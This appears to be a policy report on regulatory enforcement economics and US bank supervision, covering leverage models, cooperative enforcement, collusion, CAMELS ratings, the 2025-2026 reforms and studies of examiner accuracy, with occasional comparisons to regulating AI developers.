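Harrington's scheme gets more compliance out of a small penalty, but in this example the firm spends two years out of three in the light group, where it doesn't comply at all. The light group is attractive mostly because the firm can neglect the rules there. Allowing this may be tolerable for ordinary pollution, where the total over many years matters, but it is a bad idea where one careless year could cause a catastrophe. Lighter scrutiny would be safer if it mainly saved a careful firm time and paperwork, but the reward would then be smaller.

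The example also assumes that an inspection always reveals whether the firm has complied, which is unrealistic for unmeasured effort. If inspectors judge correctly only 80 per cent of the time, careful firms sometimes pay fines and careless ones sometimes earn release. The benefit of careful work in the heavy group then falls to about 7.5, and the firm no longer works carefully in either group.

Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model in a laboratory by moving participants between two inspection groups. Participants' compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts, which Cason and Gangadharan attribute to the limits of human calculation. Harrington assumed that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when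 penalties are restricted*, found that the result may not hold without these assumptions.

Heyes and Rickman offer another explanation for the agency's tolerance. The agency might overlook violations in some contexts in return for better compliance in others. This deal suits unmeasured effort fairly well, because a supervisor could forgive a late form from a company that had assigned its best people to a strange test result. But it works only if there are minor breaches to forgive, and a competitor fined for the same late form will reasonably ask why it was treated differently.

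### Cooperation with a threat behind it

Cooperative enforcement extends this idea to the whole relationship between regulator and firm. In *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, Scholz (1984) contrasts deterrence with a cooperative strategy of flexible, selective enforcement. Flexibility saves trouble for both the regulator and an honest firm, but a dishonest firm can exploit it. Strict enforcement against every firm prevents this but creates needless costs and hostility. Scholz uses evolutionary game theory, which studies which strategies succeed when players meet repeatedly, to find when the two sides can sustain cooperation.

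In his model the regulator must cooperate with firms that cooperate, punish evasion quickly, and return to cooperation when the firm does. The firm must also care enough about future dealings to pass up a quick gain. Suppose flexible treatment is worth 3 a year to a firm that could gain 40 once by cutting corners on an important product. At a discount factor of 0.95, the future flexibility is worth 57, so the firm does not cut corners. If there is a 20 per cent chance each year that new leadership will end the flexible treatment however the firm behaves, that flexibility is worth only 9.5 and the firm cuts corners.

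Forgiveness matters because supervisors make mistakes. If a supervisor had a one-in-five chance each year of wrongly condemning a careful firm, and never cooperated with it again after doing so, she would damage the relationship as much as that change of leadership. If she punished the firm for a limited time instead, both sides could recover from her mistake.

Penalties can also be too lenient. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) find in *Profitable Misconduct* that when deterrence is weak and harmful misconduct is profitable, reducing penalties for companies that report themselves or set up compliance programmes can increase the harm by making the misconduct more profitable. A company that expects to gain 100 from a reckless act and pay a fine of 120 will refrain, but if confessing halves the fine, it can go ahead, confess and keep 40. Regulators need some leniency to learn about hidden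 problems. The safer course is to be lenient about problems that a firm found while working carefully, and to make sure that nobody profits from causing them.

### The ratchet effect

A firm may also hide good work, because a regulator that sees it can do more may ask for more every year. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Gibbons and Henderson describe a similar problem at Toyota, where workers are supposed to suggest improvements, even ones that could make their own jobs redundant. Workers will keep these improvements to themselves if they expect managers to respond by cutting staff.

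Suppose a developer finds that it can search its models much more thoroughly than the regulator thought possible. Revealing this would earn a one-off reward worth 5, but the regulator would then expect the same thoroughness every year, at an extra cost of 1 a year. At a discount factor of 0.95, those future costs have a present value of 19, so the developer keeps quiet. A lasting relationship makes the regulator's promises more believable, but it also means that a firm that reveals what it can do will face higher demands for longer.

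The economist Malcomson found a related result for relational contracts in which workers or suppliers differ in ways that only they can observe. If the parties can't commit to turning down a better deal later, some of these types will always behave alike, because the more capable ones would lose too much by revealing their ability.

A regulator could promise not to raise its demands on a firm for several years after an improvement, but the firm would have to believe that promise too. It could instead reward the firm and then ask all its competitors to adopt the new method, so that the firm isn't put at a disadvantage. The public wants good methods to spread, so a regulator shouldn't stop raising its standards altogether. The reward for revealing a method has to be large enough to make up for the burden the firm expects from stricter demands later.

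### When the official and the firm cooperate against the public

Everything that helps a supervisor and a firm keep honest promises to each other can also help them collude. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, built the standard model of this problem. It has three levels, which here could be the public, the supervisor and the firm. The public can't observe the firm directly and relies on the supervisor to report what she finds. If she finds evidence that would hurt the firm, the firm will offer her something to conceal it. Tirole concludes that such collusion can greatly reduce supervisory effort and communication within an organization.

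A court won't enforce a secret deal between an official and a firm to hide evidence, so they have to trust each other. Their deal is therefore also a relational contract, and it must meet the same condition as an honest one. Repeated contact makes it easier for the official to believe that the firm will return a favour, perhaps with a job years later.

One reply is to pay supervisors for reporting unwelcome findings. Suppose concealing a finding would save the firm 30. If the firm could pay all of that to the supervisor for her silence, she would need a reward of at least 30 to report it. In practice the firm has to disguise the payment, which wastes part of it, so a smaller reward might be enough. Lower penalties would also reduce what the firm could offer, but they would weaken its reason to take care.

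Both remedies work less well with soft information. In Tirole's model, the supervisor can hide evidence but can't invent it. An official who reports an opinion can make it kinder, and there is no concealed document for anyone to discover. She can also threaten to make it harsher, and a reward for bad findings would encourage her to carry out the threat.

Rotating officials is more promising, provided that the firm's honest understanding is with the agency and not with one person. Suppose each official has a one in three chance of moving on every year. The discount factor for a private deal then falls from 0.95 to about 0.63, so a yearly surplus of 10 can support a favour of only about 17. The agency's promises could still support a reward of 190 if each new official honoured what the last one had agreed. The drawback of rotation is that each newcomer has to learn the firm's people and habits,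 and some of the shared understanding of good work will leave with the old official. Full notes and a period of overlap between the two would preserve part of that understanding.

A firm can also pay a supervisor not to monitor it, so that she never has any evidence to hide. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add this possibility to Tirole's model and find that her employers can ignore it if monitoring is cheap and likely to produce information. Searching for carelessness in unmeasured work is often slow and inconclusive, so her employers would need to check whether she had looked as well as what she reported. A second official could do this by sometimes repeating her interviews, without having to prove anything in court.

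## How do bank supervisors turn judgment into rewards and penalties?

American bank supervisors express their judgment as a grade from 1 (best) to 5, and Congress and the banking agencies have tied rewards and penalties to that grade. Banks with good grades pay less for deposit insurance and can expand more freely, while those with poor grades get closer supervision and, if they don't improve, legal orders.

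Three federal agencies do most bank supervision: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). They rate banks using a system called CAMELS, named after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (whether the bank can raise cash when it needs to) and sensitivity to market risk (how badly a change in interest rates or other prices could hurt it).

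### How an examination leads to a grade

An examination is a supervisor's structured review of a firm. Most banks have one about once a year, though small banks in good condition can wait longer. Suppose examiners are about to visit a mid-sized bank that lends mostly against offices and shops. They first ask for its financial reports, loan records, internal audits and board minutes, and use these to decide what to examine most closely.

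Supervisors read a sample of loan files at the bank. They check whether each borrower's income covers the payments, whether the valuation of the building securing the loan is recent, and whether the bank has set aside enough money for losses. If the bank forecasts losses with a model, they also question its assumptions and compare its past forecasts with what happened.

The examiners also talk to staff. Suppose they learn that the risk manager has spent a year asking what a sharp fall in property prices would do to the bank, and that the board has never discussed the question. Profits are high and borrowers are paying on time, so the problem doesn't show up in the accounts.

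The examiners present their criticisms at an exit meeting and then write a report. According to RegAlert's *Proposed Revisions to the Uniform Financial Institutions Rating System* (2026), they must also disclose their tentative ratings to managers and the board. The public does not see the ratings. Examiners grade each component and give the bank a composite grade. They may give some components more weight depending on the bank's risks, so the composite is not an average. A proposed revision of CAMELS, published in the Federal Register in May 2026, describes the composite grades roughly as follows.

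| Grade | Condition of the bank | Supervisors' response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound in every respect | No cause for concern |
| 2 | Fundamentally sound, with moderate weaknesses | Informal and limited |
| 3 | Unsatisfactory finances, or poor risk management that creates material financial risk | Closer supervision, perhaps with enforcement |
| 4 | Deficient finances, with failure a distinct possibility | Formal enforcement in most cases |
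| 5 | Critically deficient finances, with failure highly probable | Constant attention while the bank seeks outside help |

At the largest banks, supervision continues between examinations. Tarullo describes dedicated teams that each monitor one bank and often talk with its officials about matters no rule addresses. Supervisors can also review one issue across several banks in a horizontal examination, which helps them spot banks whose work is unusually weak.

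The Federal Reserve rates the parent companies of the largest banks under a separate system that covers capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. A company can broadly meet expectations on each component, meet them conditionally, or receive one of two failing grades, Deficient-1 and the more serious Deficient-2.

### What the management grade asks

In banking, the management grade comes closest to a grade for effort that cannot be measured. Examiners use it to rate how well directors and managers identify, measure, monitor and control the bank's risks. Under the proposed revision, examiners would consider the quality of the board's oversight, how well the bank plans for new products, whether its audits and internal information are reliable, and whether one person dominates its decisions.

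Supervisors can't answer most of these questions with a figure. A board can meet every month and receive a long risk report without ever questioning it. The property lender might get good grades on the other five components but a 3 on management because its board ignored a sensible warning.

The management grade has strongly influenced the composite grade. Under the existing CAMELS text, examiners are to give management "special consideration", and the agencies' analysis of grades from 2000 to 2025 suggested that it had mattered more than any other component, particularly in recent years. Banks complain that examiners give it too much weight. Its influence alone doesn't prove that the weight is excessive, since bad management can lead to many kinds of trouble.

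The grade is still an imperfect measure of effort. It also covers legal compliance and conflicts of interest, and an examiner who has just found many bad loans will probably think less of the managers who made them. The existing text also lists the bank's overall performance as a factor, which the proposal would remove because the other grades already cover it.

### What a grade is worth

The most finely graded reward is a lower deposit insurance premium. Under an older formula described in *FDIC small bank rule*, a well-capitalized bank with a composite grade of 1 or 2 was in the lowest of four risk categories. With a 3 it was one category higher, and with a 4 or 5 it was two higher. Within the lowest category, the FDIC set a bank's initial rate using a weighted average of its component grades and financial ratios. A better management grade could therefore reduce a bank's premium even if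 its composite grade stayed the same.

A larger reward is "well managed" status, which requires a composite grade of 1 or 2 and a satisfactory management grade. It lets a banking company expand in certain ways without asking permission. Since 1999, a company that wants to own both a commercial bank and an investment bank has also needed its insured banks to have this status. The property lender would lose the status because of its 3 on management, no matter how healthy its finances were.

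This reward has a single threshold, like the best bonus in Levin's model. A bank gains much more freedom by moving from a 3 to a 2, but no more by moving from a 2 to a 1. Banks near the threshold therefore have a strong reason to improve, while a bank with adequate management has little reason to make it excellent.

Banks also need agency approval for mergers and new branches, and agencies can refuse a merger because of concerns about "managerial resources". Tarullo notes that banks may fix problems much more diligently around the time of a merger application, because many deals can't wait. The threat of refusal matters much less to a bank that has no plans to grow.

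Penalties start with mild measures and become more severe:

- An examiner can make a supervisory observation, which is a suggestion that the bank may ignore.
- A matter requiring attention is a concern that examiners present to the board and that the bank must correct. The Federal Reserve also issues matters requiring immediate attention.
- In an informal agreement, the bank commits in writing to fix a problem, but the agency cannot enforce the commitment as it could a formal order.
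- A cease-and-desist order legally requires the bank to stop a practice or repair the damage.
- Agencies can also fine a bank, remove its officials, or end its deposit insurance, which would quickly close most banks.

These measures only punish bad work, because an adequate bank avoids them as easily as an excellent one. Lower premiums, "well managed" status and easier approvals do reward good work, but they also depend heavily on the bank's finances.

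The Federal Reserve added a more direct reward in 2026. Its *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) instructs supervisors to treat a deficiency as only an observation, in most cases, if the bank finds it and promptly starts a reasonable repair. This applies even if the deficiency would otherwise have justified a matter requiring attention, which gives banks a reason to search for their own problems. The property lender would not qualify, because its risk manager found the problem but nobody acted on it.

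### Discretion came before detailed rules

Supervisors relied on judgment long before they had a large rulebook. New York introduced periodic checks of banks in 1829, and the OCC later built a nationwide network of examiners. According to Tarullo's summary of Conti-Brown and Vanatta's history, early supervisors got their influence from their agency's other powers. The Federal Reserve could refuse to lend to a bank, and the FDIC could threaten to withdraw its deposit insurance.

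Even minimum capital ratios were only guidelines until the 1980s. When a bank fell below them, a supervisor took notice and decided whether to act. The first binding capital rule came in 1985, and federal banking regulations now fill half a dozen volumes.

Tarullo thinks this growth in rules left the purpose of supervision unclear. In the 1960s, supervisors' decisions about individual banks effectively determined how much risk of failure the country would accept in return for more lending. Capital and liquidity rules now determine this, and neither Congress nor the agencies have explained how much extra safety supervisors should demand. Tarullo argues that supervisors should protect the level of safety the rules were meant to achieve by finding activities that undermine it. A stated aim like this would also help banks, which can't easily tell what effort a supervisor will reward if she has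 no clear standard herself.

Britain gave its supervisors formal powers much later. Sam Woods, head of the country's Prudential Regulation Authority, tells this history in *Clinical supervision* (2026). In the 1920s, the governor of the Bank of England thought that Barclays and Lloyds were taking dangerous risks by buying businesses overseas. He couldn't make them sell, so he barred those businesses from using the Bank's facilities, which had little immediate effect. A series of failures in the 1970s exposed the limits of this informal approach, at a time when as few as six people may have worked directly on supervision. Parliament gave the Bank a formal supervisory role in 1979.

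British supervisors still rely on frank conversations with executives, but they can now also demand changes, impose fines, remove managers and revoke a bank's licence. They decide which risks matter most at each bank instead of applying a fixed set of metrics. Woods compares them to doctors, who form a hypothesis about what is wrong, test it, and revise the treatment as they learn more.

Woods wants supervisors to use rules as well as judgment. Without rules, he argues, banks could reasonably say that they didn't know what was expected, different supervisors would treat similar banks differently, and Parliament would struggle to hold supervisors to account. He also thinks that supervisors' close contact with banks brings an unusually high risk of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms' interests over the public's, so he considers independence of mind especially important in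 a supervisor.

Woods justifies this intrusive approach by pointing out that bank deposits serve as the public's money, so the public has an interest in the health of the bank itself. That argument doesn't apply directly to AI developers, because a financially healthy company can still release a dangerous model.

### The American retreat from discretion

Since 2025, US banking agencies have tied supervisors' judgments more closely to financial harm. Their leaders argue that examiners spent too much time on policies, procedures and documentation and too little on the risks that make banks fail. The complaint is plausible because it is easier to check that a bank has a written policy than to tell whether the policy works.

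The Federal Reserve changed how it rates the largest banks in November 2025. Previously, a company lost its "well managed" status if it failed any of the three components. A company can now keep that status with a single Deficient-1, even for governance and controls. PolicyRisk's *Fed Revamps Rating System for Big Banks and Insurers* (2025) reports that the change took effect on 16 January 2026, and that the Federal Reserve still presumes it will take formal enforcement action over any Deficient-2. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said the change would help make a bank's overall condition the main consideration in its rating (quoted in ABA Banking Journal, 2025).

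By June 2026, about 80 per cent of banks with more than $100 billion in assets counted as well managed, up sharply from 2024 (Campbell 2026, *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*). Better management may explain part of the increase, but the new definition could have raised the figure even if no bank had changed anything. The new definition also weakens the reward for good governance, because a company with strong capital and liquidity can now do poorly on governance and still count as well managed.

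The OCC and FDIC changed the grounds for enforcement by defining "unsafe or unsound practice", a phrase that Congress never defined. Agencies can issue a cease-and-desist order over such a practice. The two agencies proposed the definition in October 2025, and the final version (Federal Register, 2026) took effect on 2 November 2026. Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026) calls it the first binding regulatory definition of the term.

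To count as unsafe or unsound, a practice must now be contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have materially harmed the bank's financial condition or, if continued, be likely to do so or to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Some courts had used a broader standard from 1966, which covered imprudent conduct whose "possible consequences" included abnormal risk or loss.

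Examiners can issue a matter requiring attention on weaker evidence, as long as they reasonably expect material financial harm under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions. They can also issue one for a substantive violation of banking law. The agencies refused to set a percentage for "likely" or a dollar amount for "material" because they thought requiring examiners to quantify the harm would create a false sense of precision. Examiners therefore still use a good deal of judgment, but they have to connect a weak practice to financial harm.

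For the property lender, the examiners would have to argue that a fall in property prices was reasonably foreseeable and could do material damage. The agencies give the similar example of a bank that was vulnerable to a large rise in interest rates in 2022, to which examiners could have issued a matter requiring attention. But if the examiners could show only that the property lender's board ignored its risk manager, they could make an observation, which the lender could disregard.

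Opponents of the rule argued that supervisors would step in too late and would miss unlikely but severe dangers. For example, a practice with a 5 per cent chance of destroying a bank is not "likely" to harm it in the ordinary sense. The clause about the insurance fund partly answers this objection, because it could still cover a healthy bank that has no emergency funding plan. Opponents also said that weak policies and procedures can be early signs of financial trouble. The agencies replied that this did not match their supervisory experience.

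The agencies exempted individuals from the definition. They had planned to apply it to bank employees too, but realized that one careless lender at a large bank might never do enough damage to meet it. The lender could then move to a smaller bank and do the same thing there. A similar problem arises when a large bank is careless in one part of its business. The agencies address this by lowering the threshold for material harm at riskier and more complex banks and by looking at individual business lines, which again depends on examiners' judgment.

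The Federal Reserve did not join this rule but adopted comparable standards in its own guidance. Guynn and Williams tell supervisors to issue a matter requiring attention over a bank's safety only if the deficiency has caused significant financial harm or creates a significant probability of it. They also end horizontal reviews of the largest banks unless a senior official decides the benefits outweigh the costs. Ending these reviews will save banks time but make it harder for supervisors to compare banks' efforts.

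Other parts of the guidance should make supervision fairer. Supervisors must describe a deficiency clearly enough that a typical bank employee would know what was wrong and what would count as fixing it. The criticisms in the written report must not differ materially from those given at the exit meeting. Supervisors must also close a matter as soon as the bank has fixed it, without waiting to see whether the fix lasts. This change is riskier, because they can issue a new matter only if they notice that the fix has failed.

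The May 2026 proposal to revise CAMELS would affect the management grade most directly. It would remove the grade's "special consideration" and the criterion on how well managers respond to recommendations from auditors and supervisors. Weak risk management would generally lead to a management grade of 3 or worse only if it resulted in material financial risk, though unreliable reporting or serious violations of law could also justify such a grade. The property lender might then keep its 2 and its "well managed" status.

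The FFIEC (2026), the interagency council responsible for CAMELS, announced the final version of its revisions to the rating system on 4 December 2026 and recommended that its members adopt them. The OCC said it would soon issue its own proposal and would keep using the existing system until it had adopted changes, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

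Critics of the proposal defended the management grade as a warning system. Rossi (2026) argued in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs* that less scrutiny of management would cause regulators to miss clear signs of future problems. One comment letter, described in Morgan Lewis' *Banking agencies propose major changes to how financial institutions are rated* (2026), argued that because financial harm appears late, waiting for it could replace examiners' judgment about the future. Campbell (2026) reported in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* that both banks and supervisors found the phrase "material financial risk" ambiguous.

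Karen Petrou, a banking-policy analyst, told Campbell in *Examiner discretion takes center stage in CAMELS debate* that management is often an early indicator of trouble, but that the agencies should make the management grade largely quantitative or drop it. She suggested benchmarks for executive pay and board composition. These would be easier to defend than an examiner's opinion, but a bank could meet them without its directors listening to the risk manager.

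The council acknowledged in the proposal that managers may neglect risk controls that no longer affect their ratings, which is another instance of the multitask problem. The council expected the harm to be modest and hoped that banks would use the time they saved to deal with larger risks.

The agencies will also have fewer people to make these judgments. Tarullo cites an October 2025 Wall Street Journal report that the Federal Reserve planned to cut its bank supervision staff by 30 per cent. He argues that supervision is likely to fail when agency leaders take a light-touch approach, sharply cut its resources or stop supervisors from addressing hidden problems.

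Tarullo doesn't think more sympathetic leaders would be enough, since the supervisory failures before the bank collapses of 2023 had continued under appointees of both parties. Senior officials struggle to monitor examiners, and directing them more closely can discourage the judgment that makes supervision useful. The reforms also give banks a reason to doubt future promises. A bank that had spent years improving its governance to become "well managed" saw the requirement relaxed in January 2026, and the next bank considering such an investment will have to allow for the possibility that new leaders could change the requirement again.

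## How accurate is bank supervisors' judgment, and does it reduce risk?

American examiners have graded thousands of banks over several decades, so researchers can compare the grades with what later happened. Examiners are very good at recognizing banks that are about to fail but much worse at spotting trouble several years ahead. A bank's grade also depends partly on which examiner it gets. Stricter supervision makes banks admit losses sooner and take fewer risks, but it can reduce lending.

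The grades are confidential, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether examinations are timely and robust, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (2024). Most researchers who have studied the grades work at a banking agency or have a co-author who does.

### How much a grade depends on the examiner

Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Noise*, used the rotation of examiners among banks as a natural experiment. Within a state, examiners take turns leading examinations, so no examiner should consistently get the weakest banks. If one examiner keeps giving worse grades than her colleagues, the cause is probably the examiner rather than the banks.

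The researchers predicted each bank's composite grade from its accounts, its state and the date, and counted the gap between the actual and predicted grades as discretion. If the predicted grade was 2.2 and the examiner gave a 3, the gap was 0.8. The gap could reflect soft information about that bank, such as a board that ignores its risk manager, or the examiner's severity. Soft information should roughly average out over an examiner's many banks, but severity would recur.

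*Noisy Experts?* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, estimated how these differences affect sound banks. At each examination, a bank that would otherwise receive a 2 had a 4.2 per cent chance of receiving an unsatisfactory grade because of the examiner it drew, and a 5 per cent chance of receiving a 1 and so getting less attention than it should. If the chances were independent from one examination to the next, about a third of such banks would receive at least one unsatisfactory grade for this reason in ten examinations. The two kinds of error don't cancel out, because restricting one bank needlessly doesn't correct the neglect of another.

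A false alarm of this kind adds to *q*, the chance that a careful firm gets a bad finding, in the calculation of when careful work is worthwhile. The estimate is well below the 20 per cent in that example, but it covers only errors that depend on which examiner a bank happens to get. If every examiner in a state misjudged a bank in the same way, rotation would not reveal the mistake. The study also leaves out the largest banks, which have no regular rotation, and it has only about six examinations for each lead examiner, too few to measure any one person's habits precisely.

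The newer version explains more fully why examiners disagree. Management is the most subjective of the six components, yet its grade carries nearly half the weight in the composite. Examiners also weigh the components differently. Suppose two examiners both give the property lender a 3 on management and a 2 on everything else. The first gives management half the weight, gets 2.5, and could reasonably round up to a 3. The second gives it a fifth, gets 2.2, and rounds down to a 2, which keeps the bank in the satisfactory range.

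State and federal examiners sometimes examine a bank at the same time and write separate reports, which allows a more direct check of their judgment. Repullo (2025), in *Comments by Rafael Repullo on Weighted Noise*, notes that the two reports gave different composite grades in 28 per cent of these cases and different management grades in 31 per cent. The newer version of *Weighted Noise* covers 14,679 examinations, up from 13,020.

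State and federal examiners usually alternate. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) used this fixed schedule to compare how the two agencies treated the same bank. They found that federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners, and that banks reported more bad loans, higher capital ratios and lower returns under federal examiners. A change of examiner doesn't affect whether borrowers repay their loans, so at least some banks were probably admitting problems that they had kept quiet about under state examiners.

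The difference likely arises partly because state examiners care more about local jobs and credit, as *Supervising Failing Banks & Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Tomy, 2026) suggests. State supervisors objected to the study partly because two of its four authors worked in the Federal Reserve System. But the study compared federal and state examiners at the same banks, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that federal examiners had weaker banks.

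### What discretion adds

Disagreement may be worth tolerating if examiners with discretion notice things that don't appear in the accounts. This is hard to test because a bad grade makes a bank more careful, and if the bank then does well, an accurate warning looks like a false alarm. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this problem by studying loans made before the examination, since the grade was unlikely to affect whether those borrowers paid.

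When an examiner gave a worse grade than the accounts predicted, these older loans tended to deteriorate soon afterwards, and the bank's next grade tended to be worse too. Examiners also predicted trouble better than a simple model that used only the accounts. This is good evidence that they learn something real from interviews and files.

The newer version also compared examiners' ratings with a tougher benchmark, machine-learning models. Agarwal and colleagues found that the models were more accurate than the ratings at narrowly defined forecasts but did not reproduce the examiners' overall assessments. A regulator that only wanted to forecast bad loans would therefore do better with software. Regulators would still need examiners to judge such things as whether a board listens to warnings, because no agreed record of right answers exists for training a model.

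The examiners who used the most discretion, departing furthest from the predicted grades, did not forecast any better than their colleagues. Agarwal and colleagues also recalculated the composite grade from the examiners' component grades, using weights that limited the examiners' discretion. The recalculated composite predicted loan performance better than the one the examiners had given. They conclude that moderate limits on discretion work better than either a simple formula or unlimited discretion.

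Repullo thinks the claim that extra discretion adds only noise is too strong, because the difference behind it is only marginally significant. He also points out that noise can make banks more prudent. Agarwal and colleagues did find that banks held more capital and lent less in states where examiners were harder to predict. But unpredictability is a poor substitute for rewarding careful work, because a bank that holds extra capital in case it draws a tough examiner has no added reason to make its board listen to the risk manager.

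The European Central Bank already uses limits of this kind. Buch (2025), in *Comments on the paper by Sumit Agarwal, Bernardo Morais, Amit Seru*, describes a system in which software scores each risk and supervisors can adjust the score only within a defined range. An independent team then compares the results across banks to find outliers. Buch, who chairs the bank's supervisory board, cites research by Bobeică and Oprică showing that supervisors tend to adjust scores in similar ways when they see common warning signs, such as rising bad loans. That makes the scores more consistent, but supervisors with the same priorities can also miss the same risks.

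Buch adds that the American estimates are averages over calm years and crises. Judgment may be more useful when conditions change quickly and old statistical relationships stop holding.

Campbell reported that Republicans and banking witnesses at a House hearing wanted to curtail or even eliminate the management grade. The studies support limiting the grade's weight, but they give little support to eliminating it, since examiners using their discretion did find trouble that did not show in the accounts. Amit Seru, who co-wrote both of the rotation studies, warned in *The Hidden Risks of Simplifying US Bank Supervision* (2026) that the Federal Reserve's recent changes could make it harder to identify emerging risks.

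### Private information and the business cycle

Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, asked whether examiners depart from the grade a model predicts because they know things that the public does not. They studied 25,245 examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies (banks' parent companies) between 2005 and 2023. Their model, which used earlier grades, accounts and market data, explained 70 to 80 per cent of the variation in grades. The unexplained share somewhat understates what supervisors contribute, because the earlier grades were also supervisors' judgments.

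If private information explained the rest, examiners should depart further from the model where they could learn more, and they did, slightly. Their departures were 0.027 of a grade larger in on-site examinations than in off-site ones, about 12 per cent of the average departure. They were 0.033 of a grade smaller when the examiner worked 50 miles or more from the bank. The difference between on-site and off-site examinations appeared mainly at privately held banks, about which the public knows less.

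Tomy objects that the unexplained part also contains random error and anything the model left out. A grade that departs further from the model's prediction also isn't necessarily more accurate. An examiner who spends weeks at a bank learns more about it, but she may also come to like its managers, and both could move her grade away from the prediction.

Some of the lenient grades seem to have been mistakes. Banks with unexpectedly lenient grades later had more bad loans, by about 0.1 percentage points compared with an average of 1.3 per cent. If examiners had been lenient because they knew something good about these banks, the banks should have had fewer bad loans. Either the examiners had misjudged the banks or their leniency encouraged the banks to take more risk.

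Strictness also changed over time. Compared with the model's predictions, grades were most lenient during the 2008 financial crisis, by 0.28 of a grade, and strictest in 2014, by 0.08, as new post-crisis rules took effect. They became lenient again before the bank failures of 2023. Beyhaghi and colleagues are concerned about leniency in booms, but grades were more lenient during the crisis, perhaps because banks' finances deteriorated faster than examiners revised their grades, or because examiners were reluctant to make the crisis worse.

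Earlier evidence also suggests that examiners' standards change over time. Curry, Fissel and Hanweck (2008), in *Is there cyclical bias in bank holding company risk ratings?*, found some signs of examiner bias between 1986 and 2003, with examiners sometimes departing from their standards when the business cycle turned. A bank deciding how carefully to lend therefore has to guess how strict its examiners will be when they judge the results.

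### Imminent and distant failures

The strongest evidence that supervisors' judgment is accurate comes from banks close to collapse. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) combined the grades from more than 200,000 examinations between 2000 and 2023 with the records of about 550 failures. In the year before failure, 70 per cent of the failing banks' grades were 5s and only 7 per cent were 1s or 2s. A bank with a 5 had a 30 per cent chance of failing within three years, compared with 6 per cent for a bank with a 4 and close to zero for a bank with a 1 or 2.

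Supervisors' grades can identify about 75 per cent of the banks that fail within a year while flagging fewer than 1 per cent of those that survive. But only about 0.3 per cent of banks fail each year, so false alarms can still outnumber correct warnings. Among 10,000 banks, of which 29 are about to fail, the grades would identify about 22 of the 29 and also flag up to 100 banks that survive. Some of those 100 may have survived because supervisors intervened, in which case the warnings were correct.

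Tomy considers a one-year forecast an easy test. Simple accounting ratios can predict bankruptcy a year ahead, and a supervisor might give a 5 only once everyone can see that the bank will fail. Supervisors also help decide when a bank closes, so their grades partly predict their own actions. Of 557 commercial bank failures since 2000, all but 28 happened on a Friday, when the FDIC prefers to close banks.

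Ratings predict failure much less accurately over longer periods. In conference slides on the same research, Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) compared how well ratings and accounting figures distinguish banks that will fail from banks that won't. Each score below is the probability that a method ranks a failing bank as riskier than a surviving one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Information used | Failure within one year | Failure four to five years ahead |
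|---|---|---|
| Supervisors' grades | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Accounting figures | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Both | 0.96 | 0.79 |

Four to five years ahead, supervisors' grades add almost no warning beyond what banks' accounts already provide. Rapid loan growth alone is a better warning than the composite grade. In the five years before failure, just over half of failing banks' grades were still 1s or 2s. The slides describe the ratings as "reactive, rather than proactive".

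This is a serious weakness if the aim is to reward careful work. Loans made recklessly in a boom go bad years later, so a supervisor's grade can discourage reckless lending only if she notices it at the time. The management grade might give earlier warning than the composite. Tomy asks which components best predict failure, and the answer would help in deciding how much weight to give the management grade.

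### Stricter supervision in the 2008 crisis

Correia and colleagues also used the alternation between state and federal examiners to study how supervision affects banks. Some banks were due for a federal examination in the 18 months after Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008 only because a state agency had led their last one. Before the crisis, these banks had almost the same grades and finances as banks due for a state examination. Once examiners marked a bank as troubled, overstretched supervisors kept returning to it, so an early federal visit led to stricter supervision throughout the crisis.

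The table gives the estimated effects up to the end of 2013.

| Outcome | Effect of stricter supervision | Average for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Composite grade | 0.22 worse | 2.05 |
| Chance of public enforcement action | 5.7 percentage points higher | 18% |
| Chance of failure | 3.2 percentage points higher | 3.4% |
| Time from Lehman's failure to the bank's failure | 432 days shorter | 962 days |
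| Insurance fund's loss on a failed bank | 9.2 percentage points lower | 22% of the bank's assets |
| Loan growth | 5.8 percentage points lower | 14% |

Stricter supervision caused more banks to fail because examiners made banks recognize losses and then closed the banks that could not survive them. Correia and colleagues infer that lenient supervisors let some banks stay open that stricter ones would have closed. Banks under stricter supervision also paid less in dividends, by a total of 1.4 per cent of their pre-crisis assets over the period, which left them more money to absorb losses.

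The 9.2 points in the insurance result are a share of each failed bank's assets. The estimate covers only the 116 banks that failed and is significant only at the 10 per cent level. More banks failed under strict supervision, so the result doesn't mean that strict supervision reduced the fund's total losses.

Suppose 1,000 banks had strict supervision and 1,000 banks of the same size had lenient supervision. To match the estimates, about 50 of the strictly supervised banks would fail, costing the fund 20 per cent of their assets, while 18 of the others would fail at a cost of 29 per cent. The fund would lose the equivalent of ten banks' assets in the strict group and about five in the lenient group. Strict supervision could therefore have nearly doubled the fund's losses by 2013, even though it made each failure less costly. Some of the leniently supervised banks may have caused losses later,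 but others may have recovered with the economy.

The loss on each failed bank fell, probably in part because strict supervisors closed healthier banks. Correia and colleagues estimate that faster closure accounts for at most about a third of the reduction.

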